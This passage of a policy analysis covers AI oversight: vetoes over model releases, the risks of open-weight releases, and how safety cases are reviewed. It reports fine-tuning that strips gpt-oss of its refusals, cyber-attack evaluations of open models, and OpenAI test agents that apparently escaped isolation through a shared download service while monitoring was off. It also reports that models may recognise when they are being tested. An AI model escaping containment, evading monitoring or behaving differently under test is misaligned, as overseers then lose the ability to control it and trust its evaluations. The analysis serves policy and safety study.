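A rich company can pay a verifier, answer a regulator and wait out a 45-day order more easily than a start-up can. OpenAI wants a law that reduces risk "without locking today's industry structure into law". All the designs with published thresholds exempt small companies from their heaviest duties, but the way they measure size can also exempt a dangerous developer.

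A laboratory that spends $4 billion a year on AI but has no product or revenue would not need a verifier under the FRONTIER Act, because that requirement applies only to developers that exceed $5 billion in revenue and spend at least $10 billion on AI over three years. The Kill Switch Act would not cover the laboratory either, because it applies to companies that sell access and earn at least $500 million from it. Anthropic's framework would cover the laboratory if the laboratory's models took enough computation to train, because a company can qualify through either revenue or research spending.

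The FRONTIER Act partly closes this gap because the Secretary's emergency power applies to any developer of a frontier model, regardless of revenue. But without a verifier inside the laboratory, the Secretary might never learn of the danger.

### Defenders who need the model

A ban on the model in the invented case would also keep it from vaccine researchers and people doing unrelated work. The FRONTIER Act deals with this better than the other proposals whose details are public, because an order can apply to particular people, uses or means of access, or only if specified safeguards are absent. The Secretary could let the developer launch a version that refuses detailed questions about viruses, and let approved laboratories use the full model.

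The Kill Switch Act also allows limited measures, such as suspending certain accounts, but only after an incident. OpenAI would let developers share a model with trusted testing partners, who look for faults in it, before or during CAISI's review, but does not extend this permission to hospitals or other ordinary defenders. S. 2938 defines deployment as giving access to anyone outside the developer's custody, so a developer that had not fully cooperated could not lawfully give a copy to even one vaccine laboratory.

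### Limiting the official who decides

An official with a veto may use it carelessly or for political reasons. To guard against this, Anthropic proposes limiting the grounds for a veto and, under one option, requiring a judge's consent. The Kill Switch Act has a more objective trigger, since ten deaths are easier to verify than a future risk, but it cannot prevent the first disaster.

The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act before explaining why. Final orders must be public, apart from redactions, and Congress must receive a copy of every order within three days. But the Secretary is a political appointee who can choose the officer who runs the hearing. A developer with a good case could lose 45 days before an ordinary court could hear the case.

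For the biological case, I would still accept that delay rather than require the agency to win in court before launch day, because nobody can recall instructions that a user has saved. Anthropic's temporary restriction would be a better compromise if Congress set a short period, perhaps two weeks. The agency could stop the launch at once, and the restriction would end after that period unless a judge upheld it. The judge would have little time to learn the science, but could at least check that the evaluator was qualified and had made the finding.

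The FRONTIER Act would also make its emergency order the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If that clause had been law in June, the Commerce Department could not have used export controls on that ground. It would have had to state the preliminary basis for an emergency order and offer Anthropic a hearing.

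Officials might get around the clause by giving another reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign army. But the clause covers any action taken "in substantial part" because of catastrophic risk, so the developer could sue. The court would then have to decide what the officials' real reason was.

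## Releasing model weights

An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could make a company stop selling access to a dangerous model within days. It would achieve much less if the company had already published the model's weights, because other people would have copies that neither the company nor the government could switch off.

### What a later order could still achieve

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor the model's use, strengthen its safeguards or withdraw it, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI is a UK government body that tests both closed and open models.

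Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests before they publish its weights, but other people can then train it to comply again. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI by rewarding a model for answering unsafe requests, as they report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The model's refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and with a little tuning it kept its general abilities.

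After release, download sites can still remove the files, cloud companies can stop hosting the model, and officials can warn likely targets. These measures would inconvenience casual users, but a criminal gang that already had the model on its own computers could ignore them. The share of harm that a later review can still prevent in the earlier loss model is therefore close to zero. Weight release is the clearest case for a veto when judged on irreversibility alone.

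But users also benefit from having a model that nobody can take away. Fable's customers lost access to it in June because the US government objected, whereas a hospital that had downloaded an open model could have kept using it.

### What a release adds

A release's marginal risk is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do. If three models that can help someone make a virus are already free to download, a fourth with the same ability adds little risk. With the values in the earlier calculation, blocking a release is worthwhile only if it adds at least roughly a fifth of the harm.

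The US government took this approach in July 2024, when the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration published a report on open-weight models. The agency found too little evidence to justify restricting them, but advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew. In January 2025, the Biden administration put export controls on the weights of some advanced closed models and exempted published weights. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

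An overseer that judges releases only by their marginal risk can approve a series of small increases that add up to a large one. Suppose it allows any release that scores no more than five points above the best open model on a test of dangerous biology. Ten successive releases could then raise the best open score by 50 points. The overseer also needs an absolute limit, a level of ability beyond which it rejects even small increases.

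### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI used both kinds of test before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills and millions of dollars for computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to search the web while solving problems. The model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so OpenAI used o3, one of its closed models, to insert errors into real procedures and then trained gpt-oss to spot them. For cyberattacks, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on hacking puzzles.

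The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the strongest open model in biology, but on most tests an existing open model scored at or near the level of the version OpenAI planned to publish. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the altered model scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level cybersecurity puzzles. No model completed any of the five simulated network attacks, even with hints.

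OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach the company's "High" danger level in either field. The company also decided that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

That comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, because OpenAI had not given its rivals' models the same malicious training. The baseline also changed during the assessment, when two Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out and OpenAI found that they had largely caught up. Their release reduced the marginal risk of gpt-oss, although gpt-oss itself was no safer than before.

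OpenAI asked the computer scientist Daniel Kang, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and METR to review its method. The reviewers saw a draft paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question the researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they considered most urgent. It added training data on laboratory mistakes, created a new test from procedures not available online, replaced an outdated virology test and tried stronger supporting software in the hacking tests.

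One of the urgent recommendations OpenAI rejected was to drop an imperfect test of laboratory troubleshooting from its danger criteria. OpenAI replied that removing it would leave a major gap. Keeping the test could have affected the company's conclusion, because troubleshooting was where gpt-oss fell short of human experts. However, the model also fell short on the new test, which gives that conclusion some independent support.

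The reviewers' comments were advisory, and OpenAI published a summary of which suggestions it had accepted and rejected. Their advice clearly improved the evidence, but OpenAI had asked them to check the method, not to decide whether to release the model. An overseer with a veto could have insisted on the remaining tests, though on this evidence it would probably have approved gpt-oss.

### The gap between open and closed models

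The best open models are now Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among them. British and American officials have tested several recent Chinese models and found that open models still trail the best closed ones by some months.

How far open-weight models trail closed ones depends on the test. In April 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier overall. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June, had overall capabilities similar to those of a closed model from the previous December, and cyber capabilities similar to those of one from February. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on individual hacking skills and nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

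Defenders can use this gap to prepare if they have the closed models. The equation in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* implies that defenders who need six months on average have a 63% to 81% chance of finishing within the 2025 gap, but only a 49% to 69% chance within the 2026 gap.

The gap between open and closed models could widen again. AISI warns that its comparison doesn't show whether open models will match the large jump in cyber capability it saw in April in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

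The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on July 16. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports its results on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven.

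In a separate test on flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, while the best closed models did so on about half the tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

An open model can be well behind the frontier and still be dangerous. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone gave it a way in, although the simulated network had no staff or security software defending it. An older model can also be useful to attackers if it costs far less to run. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

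### Who benefits from open weights

Released weights helped defenders after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The company's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers, which kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. A veto on releasing GLM-5.2's weights would have left the staff worse off against attackers that were running on closed models.

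Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with more than 270 signatories by early August, argues that such access helps defenders generally. It also says that open models let small organisations use AI cheaply, let customers control their own data and prevent a few companies from dominating the industry. It accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but opposes a ban. AISI also values open models for research because some safety experiments require access to the weights.

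Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposes a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But in a reply on behalf of Anthropic, he disputes the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gives the example of biology, where someone might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence would take years to produce and distribute.

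Both sides may be right about different dangers. A company can install a software patch overnight, but vaccinating a country takes much longer, so an overseer should set a stricter limit for biological abilities than for cyber ones.

Commercial interests affect both sides too. Nvidia and Microsoft earn money when people run open models on their chips and cloud servers, and Anthropic competes with those models. But OpenAI and Google, which both sell access to closed models, also signed the letter.

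A veto could also concentrate power. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* asks whether restrictions would make people safer or mainly strengthen the largest AI labs. A veto would also give the government more power, because open models are the only ones it cannot switch off by pressuring their developer. European politicians who called American control over closed models a "kill switch" would have even more reason to object if the US government also decided which open models they could download. These arguments are strong against a broad veto, but much weaker against blocking a model that could help kill many people.

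### Developers in other countries

An American overseer could stop Meta from publishing a model, but it would have no direct authority over Moonshot, a Chinese developer. It could try to make Chinese models harder to use in the United States. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described sanctions as "on the table" and mentions a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

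Neither measure would do much about misuse. As Amodei points out, would-be attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. They could download the weights from a foreign site or use copies they already have. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at the right points in the supply chain, even though developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. Just Security is more doubtful, arguing that controls may buy time but can no longer determine which country leads in AI.

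If American developers had to withhold the weights of models that only equalled open Chinese ones, their users would lose the benefits and nobody would be much safer. But the most capable models are American and closed, so publishing the weights of one would give everyone abilities that no open Chinese model yet offers. American law can therefore reach the models whose release would add the most risk.

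Amodei thinks that safety testing would have to be global to be effective, and that China might cooperate on the risk of biological weapons because it would be in danger too. If China did cooperate, a veto could last longer than the few months it now takes foreign developers to catch up.

### Why the American framework leaves open models out

The White House's August framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release, according to Axios. It therefore gives reviewers no role before someone publishes an open model, even though the release cannot be reversed. Reviewers can spend up to 30 days on a closed model, which its developer could still withdraw later.

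The exemption has a political explanation. White House adviser David Sacks has publicly championed open weights, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). According to TechCentral.ie, the exemption is probably meant to keep the United States competitive with China, and Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that officials may want more American open models.

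The exemption also has a practical explanation. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the voluntary framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models. He is right, but that doesn't justify exempting American developers, who could submit an open model for review as easily as a closed one.

The exemption also gives developers a bad incentive, since they could avoid the review by publishing their weights. Few would give away a valuable product to save 30 days, but a developer that already planned to publish would have no reason to wait for a test. Tech Policy Press published a sensible middle position, that banning open models would be a terrible idea but their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. Officials may come to agree. The Daily Signal reported that they told companies in August they were considering whether to extend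 the framework to open models.

The U.S. Senate's S. 2938 has no such gap, because its definition of deployment includes "releasing an open-source" system. A developer would have to join the Energy Department's testing programme before publishing the weights. The bill also treats anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system for commercial use as a developer, so a start-up that retrained a downloaded model might have to join the programme, even for a narrow use such as reading X-rays.

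As with any other release under the bill, though, officials could not block publication because of what the tests had found.

### Which releases to block

| Design | Which releases must wait | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto over every release | All of them | Developers can't argue that their model falls outside the rule | Thousands of harmless models wait too |
| Veto triggered by tested capability | Models that pass a danger limit | Most developers can publish freely | Tests may miss an ability that someone brings out later |
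| Controlled service before publication | Models at or near the frontier | The overseer and defenders learn from real use | Supervised customers may not behave like criminals |

A veto over every release would be unworkable. Hugging Face already hosts more than a million models, many of them slightly modified versions of other people's models. An overseer would either fall far behind or approve most models without looking at them.

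A capability trigger would exempt nearly all weight releases from needing approval. Only developers of large models would have to test for dangerous abilities, and only those whose models exceeded a set limit would need approval. The test should include retraining the model to bring out dangerous abilities, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because a published model's refusals are weak evidence of what it will do after someone retrains it. An independent evaluator should do the retraining, since a developer that wants to publish has no reason to try very hard.

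The limit would also need a safety margin. Attackers will have years to improve a published model with techniques developed after the evaluator tested it, and computing that cost millions of dollars in 2025 will get cheaper. Developers can't easily remove the danger in advance. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data in gpt-oss's training, but Wallace and colleagues found no clear reduction in the model's biological abilities. Anthropic considers newer methods of modular training promising, and a developer that could prove they worked would have a good argument for approval.

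Offering a model through a service the developer controls before publishing its weights would give an overseer evidence that a laboratory test can't. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3, promising to publish the weights by July 27, 11 days after launch. UK AISI and CAISI released a preliminary assessment on July 23, and their overall cyber score for the model came from a single set of tests. If they had held a veto, they would have had four days left to use it. Eleven days is long enough to discover an obvious danger, but too short to learn much from customers or fix flaws that attackers might exploit.

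A six-month delay would be more useful, and it might hurt American developers less than it seems. The best open models trail the closed frontier in cyber capability by four to seven months, so an American frontier model published after six months would be roughly level with its Chinese rivals. The developer could sell access in the meantime. A small laboratory that couldn't afford the servers could let a cloud company run the model.

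*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release, with developers earning more openness by assessing risks and demonstrating safety. A similar tiered system would work well here. Developers could immediately publish the weights of models below the danger limit. For models above it, they could offer a controlled service, subject to any approval that required, but would need separate approval to publish the weights.

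If the overseer doesn't respond at that last step, the release should stay blocked, because an overlooked application could otherwise lead to a permanent mistake. American law may limit how long the block can last without a decision. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as protected speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must either license a film or go to court within a short, fixed period. If judges treated weights like films, the overseer would need to have its evidence ready by the end of the controlled service and then persuade a court to extend the block.

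Overseers should also be willing to reconsider a refusal when someone else publishes a comparable model. Blocking the release would then do little except send the developer's users to the competitor.

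## Accepting a safety case

A developer that wants to publish a model's weights, or to let its agents onto a wider network, has to persuade somebody that the danger is small enough. A safety case sets out the argument and evidence for this. Most AI companies today both write the argument and judge it themselves.

### An argument and its weak point

Suppose that OpenAI had written a safety case before it restarted its hacking tests in July 2026. It might have looked like this:

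| Part | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The tests will harm nobody outside the company | The three sub-claims below |
| Sub-claim | The agents cannot reach the internet | Engineers' tests of the isolated network |
| Sub-claim | Each agent works alone, so one agent's trick cannot spread | A separate workspace for each agent |
| Sub-claim | Staff would notice an escape in time to stop it | Alerts from monitoring software |
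| Unstated assumption | The shared download service carries only software | None |

The agents' behaviour in May had already shown that the assumption was false. The sub-claims about isolation and about working alone both depended on it, so both fail, although they looked like separate protections. The sub-claim about monitoring also fails, because OpenAI did not run its monitoring software on these tests.

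Saying that an overseer "approved the safety case" can mean three different things. A reviewer may have checked that the argument is complete, meaning that every claim has evidence and every important assumption is written down. An expert may have judged that the argument succeeds. Or an official may have permitted the activity that the safety case covers.

In the example, a careful clerk could have sent the document back as incomplete, because there were no alerts to cite. Judging the isolation would have taken an expert, who might still have got it wrong. Permission also depends on the stakes, not just the argument. An official could sensibly allow a test with a weak safety case if it ran on a computer with no network connection, but forbid one with a strong safety case if it still had a 1% chance of causing an epidemic.

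### Consent at a hold point

In Britain, a nuclear reactor's operator writes the safety case and stays legally responsible for it. But the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets hold points at important stages, such as pouring the first concrete for a reactor building, and the operator may not go past one without ONR's consent. ONR's specialists examine a sample of the case before they decide, concentrating on the parts that matter most.

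In 2018 the operator EDF found more cracks in the graphite core of a reactor at Hunterston B, in Scotland, than its safety case allowed. The reactor stayed shut while EDF wrote a new case. The UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, let it restart in August 2020 for about six months of operation.

The old safety case included a limit, so nobody had to argue about whether the case still applied. An AI developer could likewise state which test result, or which change in an agent's access, would end its safety case. ONR also accepted the new argument only for a limited period. Time limits would suit AI models even better, because evidence about them goes out of date within months. But EDF lost more than two years of output from that reactor, and British nuclear inspectors have decades of experience with graphite, far more than anyone has with frontier models.

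### How an approval becomes empty

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, which the *Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, called "a lamentable job from start to finish".

BAE Systems, the company that wrote most of the case, had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, and did not tell the Ministry of Defence how many. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off without having read BAE's reports. The people involved assumed that a type of aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe, so they treated the case as paperwork to confirm this.

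Anyone who counted the open hazards could have rejected that document without knowing anything about fuel pipes. This is a good argument for letting an outsider reject a safety case that is incomplete. Checking for completeness takes little expertise, and an honest reviewer will rarely get it badly wrong.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could veto the Boeing 737 MAX, since no airline could fly the aircraft until the FAA certified it. But the FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

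The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on data from a single sensor. Boeing made the software considerably more powerful during development, and some FAA staff who needed to know did not learn of the change. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

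In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the FAA had formal authority, but Boeing had much of the real authority. Boeing employees judged the company's aircraft on the FAA's behalf. In a 2016 Boeing survey that a House committee later obtained, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure. Since 2020, Congress has required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it.

An AI overseer will have to rely on the developer's staff too, because they know the system best. The staff could run the routine tests, but the overseer should itself examine any assumption that would invalidate the whole argument if it were false, such as the one about the download service. It should also be told about every later change that affects such an assumption.

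### What AI developers argue

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that an AI system is safe into four types: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures would stop it, it is trustworthy enough not to try, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. Inability is the easiest to test, but the argument stops holding as models improve. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's clearest tests no longer detect gains in capability, which pushes the company towards arguments that are harder to check.

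Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has much of the structure of a safety case. One of the eight claims in its misalignment section is that the models are "very unlikely" to have severe, unknown misalignment running through all their behaviour. Four sub-claims support it, drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training methods Anthropic used, and its tests of the finished models. Anthropic words none of the four more strongly than "unlikely", and two only as "somewhat unlikely".

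Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion, but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that the model is safe rather than misaligned, and each of the four lines of evidence is three times as likely to turn up if it is safe. If the four are independent, the odds of safety become 3⁴, or 81 to 1, and the chance of misalignment is about 1.2%. One limitation Anthropic lists for its argument is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If that made two of the four lines worthless, the odds would fall to 9 to 1 and the chance of misalignment would rise to 10%.

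A reviewer could confirm in an afternoon that all four sub-claims have evidence attached. But the conclusion depends on how far the sub-claims rely on each other, which is much harder to find out.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, the evaluator that also investigated the Hugging Face attack, has reviewed Anthropic's risk arguments since 2025. The best-documented review is of a February 2026 report in which Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development.

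METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes what Anthropic gave a small METR team: a confidential supplement, an internal review of the report, some results from its monitoring for faster AI research, and the questions from a staff survey. The two sides talked in a shared Slack channel. METR sent a list of disagreements on March 25, 19 days after starting, and a draft review on April 14.

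Most of Anthropic's own tests had become too easy to be informative, so its conclusion rested mainly on that survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 49% would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero.

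Anthropic asked the five employees who at first gave a higher answer to clarify what they had meant, but did not ask those whose answers implied less risk. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also objected that AI could speed up research dramatically without fully automating it. If models did all the engineering and experiments while people chose the research direction, the danger might arrive before a model met Anthropic's threshold.

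METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because of its own evaluations and because nobody had credibly reported Opus 4.6 automating an important field during months of public use.

The review had a small effect. METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey, so it dropped that objection from an updated version of the review. The review could not have affected the model's release, which had happened months earlier. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review's publication, but it allowed it without removing anything.

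The disagreement over Anthropic's August report was more serious. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had far more access this time, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it.

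That result is awkward for Anthropic, whose own framework for legislators recommends that the public be able to reach a similar conclusion without seeing the confidential material. The secrecy may still be justified, since publishing methods that speed up AI research could add to the danger the report is about. METR at least had the right to say how much was missing.

### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

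Anthropic has since given its reviewers a stronger position. In October, it announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Boero reports that the six evaluators can publish their conclusions without a company veto (*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

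Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to decline the audit. Still, these ties did not stop METR from publishing uncomfortable findings about Anthropic twice in 2026.

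Financial ties are a plainer conflict of interest. In September, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly, though it says that pooled or government funding would be better and that neither exists yet.

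If several developers pooled their funding for evaluators, no single developer could punish an evaluator by withholding its fee. Assigning evaluators at random would keep developers from shopping for a lenient one. Suppose there are five licensed evaluators, each with an independent 20% chance of accepting a bad argument. A developer that can try all five has a 67% chance of finding one that accepts it, compared with 20% for a developer assigned one at random. Random assignment works only if there are several competent evaluators, which is doubtful at present.

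Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, puts more trust in competition. King expects developers choosing a verifier under the FRONTIER Act to avoid any known for being slow or incompetent. They probably would, but they might also avoid one known for refusing approval, as GAO's test with a fake medical device showed for commercial ethics committees. King answers that the government could revoke a lenient verifier's licence, but officials would first have to notice the leniency, and they might not until after an accident.

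California's new law on evaluators does much less. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The agency must also write procedures for suspending them, for example over a conflict of interest.

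Developers do not have to hire one of these organisations, but those that do may pay market rates as long as the fee does not depend on the result. The organisation must report to the state every year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but the law does not require it to report its findings about any model. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

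The final version of SB 813 is less ambitious than earlier ones. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described an earlier version that would have set up a commission to publish safety standards. The law firm Pillsbury thought the 2025 version might give certified developers a defence in court. The final law makes an audit relevant to a lawsuit but not conclusive. That is an improvement, because if a certificate had protected developers from liability, they would have had a strong reason to choose a lenient evaluator.

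### Whether anyone can give a verdict yet

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and good scores may only show that training taught the model to do well on the test. An evaluator asked for a pass or fail verdict would have to rely on opaque judgment, and Cotra doubts that safety standards can develop that way.

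The reviews of Anthropic support Cotra's description. Two groups of capable people looked at the same confidential evidence and could not settle whether the models had crossed a threshold. If METR had been able to veto the answer, it would have decided partly on a hunch.

But Anthropic's answer depends on the same uncertain science. When nobody can tell whether an argument succeeds, the developer would also be guessing, and it has the most to gain from concluding that it does.

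The developer can also change the threshold its models are judged against. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous people. According to The Next Web, it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledges that its models may give such people significant help, but finds that they do not meet the new threshold. The old wording was vague, and Anthropic may have had good reasons to replace it. Still, not many people would be convinced by a developer's finding that its models fall below a threshold if the developer could change that threshold after seeing the evidence.

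Anthropic has an internal check on its risk reports. The company says that since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a report and approve the reviewers. As of August the trust had not requested one, The Next Web reports.

The immaturity of the science matters more for some activities than for others. In the earlier expected-loss example, the overseer wrongly judged 10% of safe models to be unsafe. Suppose that weak methods raise this to 40%. If a wrongful block causes a loss of 5, the veto's expected loss rises from 3.49 to 4.96, still well below the expected loss of 10 without oversight. If a wrongful block causes a loss of 50, the expected loss rises from 7.9 to 22.6, and the veto does more harm than good. An overseer with crude methods might therefore be useful at a hold point before a risky internal test, where a wrongful block delays work by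 a few days, but damaging if it had to approve every product.

### A veto or a published dissent

If an external overseer could veto acceptance, the developer could not rely on its safety case until the overseer agreed that the argument succeeded. The alternative is for the overseer to publish a dissent explaining where the argument fails. The developer would then have to answer publicly but could still go ahead.

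In its review of the February report, METR found the conclusion correct but the argument for it inadequate. If Anthropic had needed METR's acceptance to sell Opus 4.6, a bad survey could have kept the model off the market even though METR thought it posed very little risk of this kind. But Anthropic would also have had a strong reason to repeat the survey with better questions, which would have taken perhaps a week. Because METR could only dissent, Anthropic could correct one sentence and keep the survey.

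A dissent is also more useful to the field than a pass or fail, from which other developers learn almost nothing. They can use METR's list of faults to avoid the same mistakes in their own surveys. Other outsiders can also use it to disagree with the evaluator, which is useful when nobody has a proven method.

The dissent must arrive before the decision to have much influence. The developer could be required to delay the activity until the evaluator has reported and the developer has answered each serious objection. The evaluator would have a deadline so that it could not block the activity by delaying its report. If the evaluator reports that it lacked the necessary access, the case is incomplete and the activity should not start. When the two disagree about whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, the developer could apply the stricter safeguards until they resolve it, much as OpenAI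 has sometimes done when it was unsure about its own models.

Secrecy is the main weakness of this arrangement. Outsiders can put pressure on a developer only if they can tell who is right, which they could not do in November because most of the important evidence was missing from METR's assessment. Google's experiment with AVERI, an AI auditing group, had a similar limit. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI tested a Gemini model without showing Google the questions or seeing the model's weights, but the results went to Google in confidence and nobody published a safety score.

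A developer that ignores a good objection will lose outsiders' trust if they can see the evidence. When only the evaluator can see it, the developer can reply that the evaluator misread the data, and no outsider can check. The evaluator's dissent then carries little more weight than private advice. If an activity could do irreversible harm and its evidence has to stay secret, the evaluator therefore needs the power to withhold permission.
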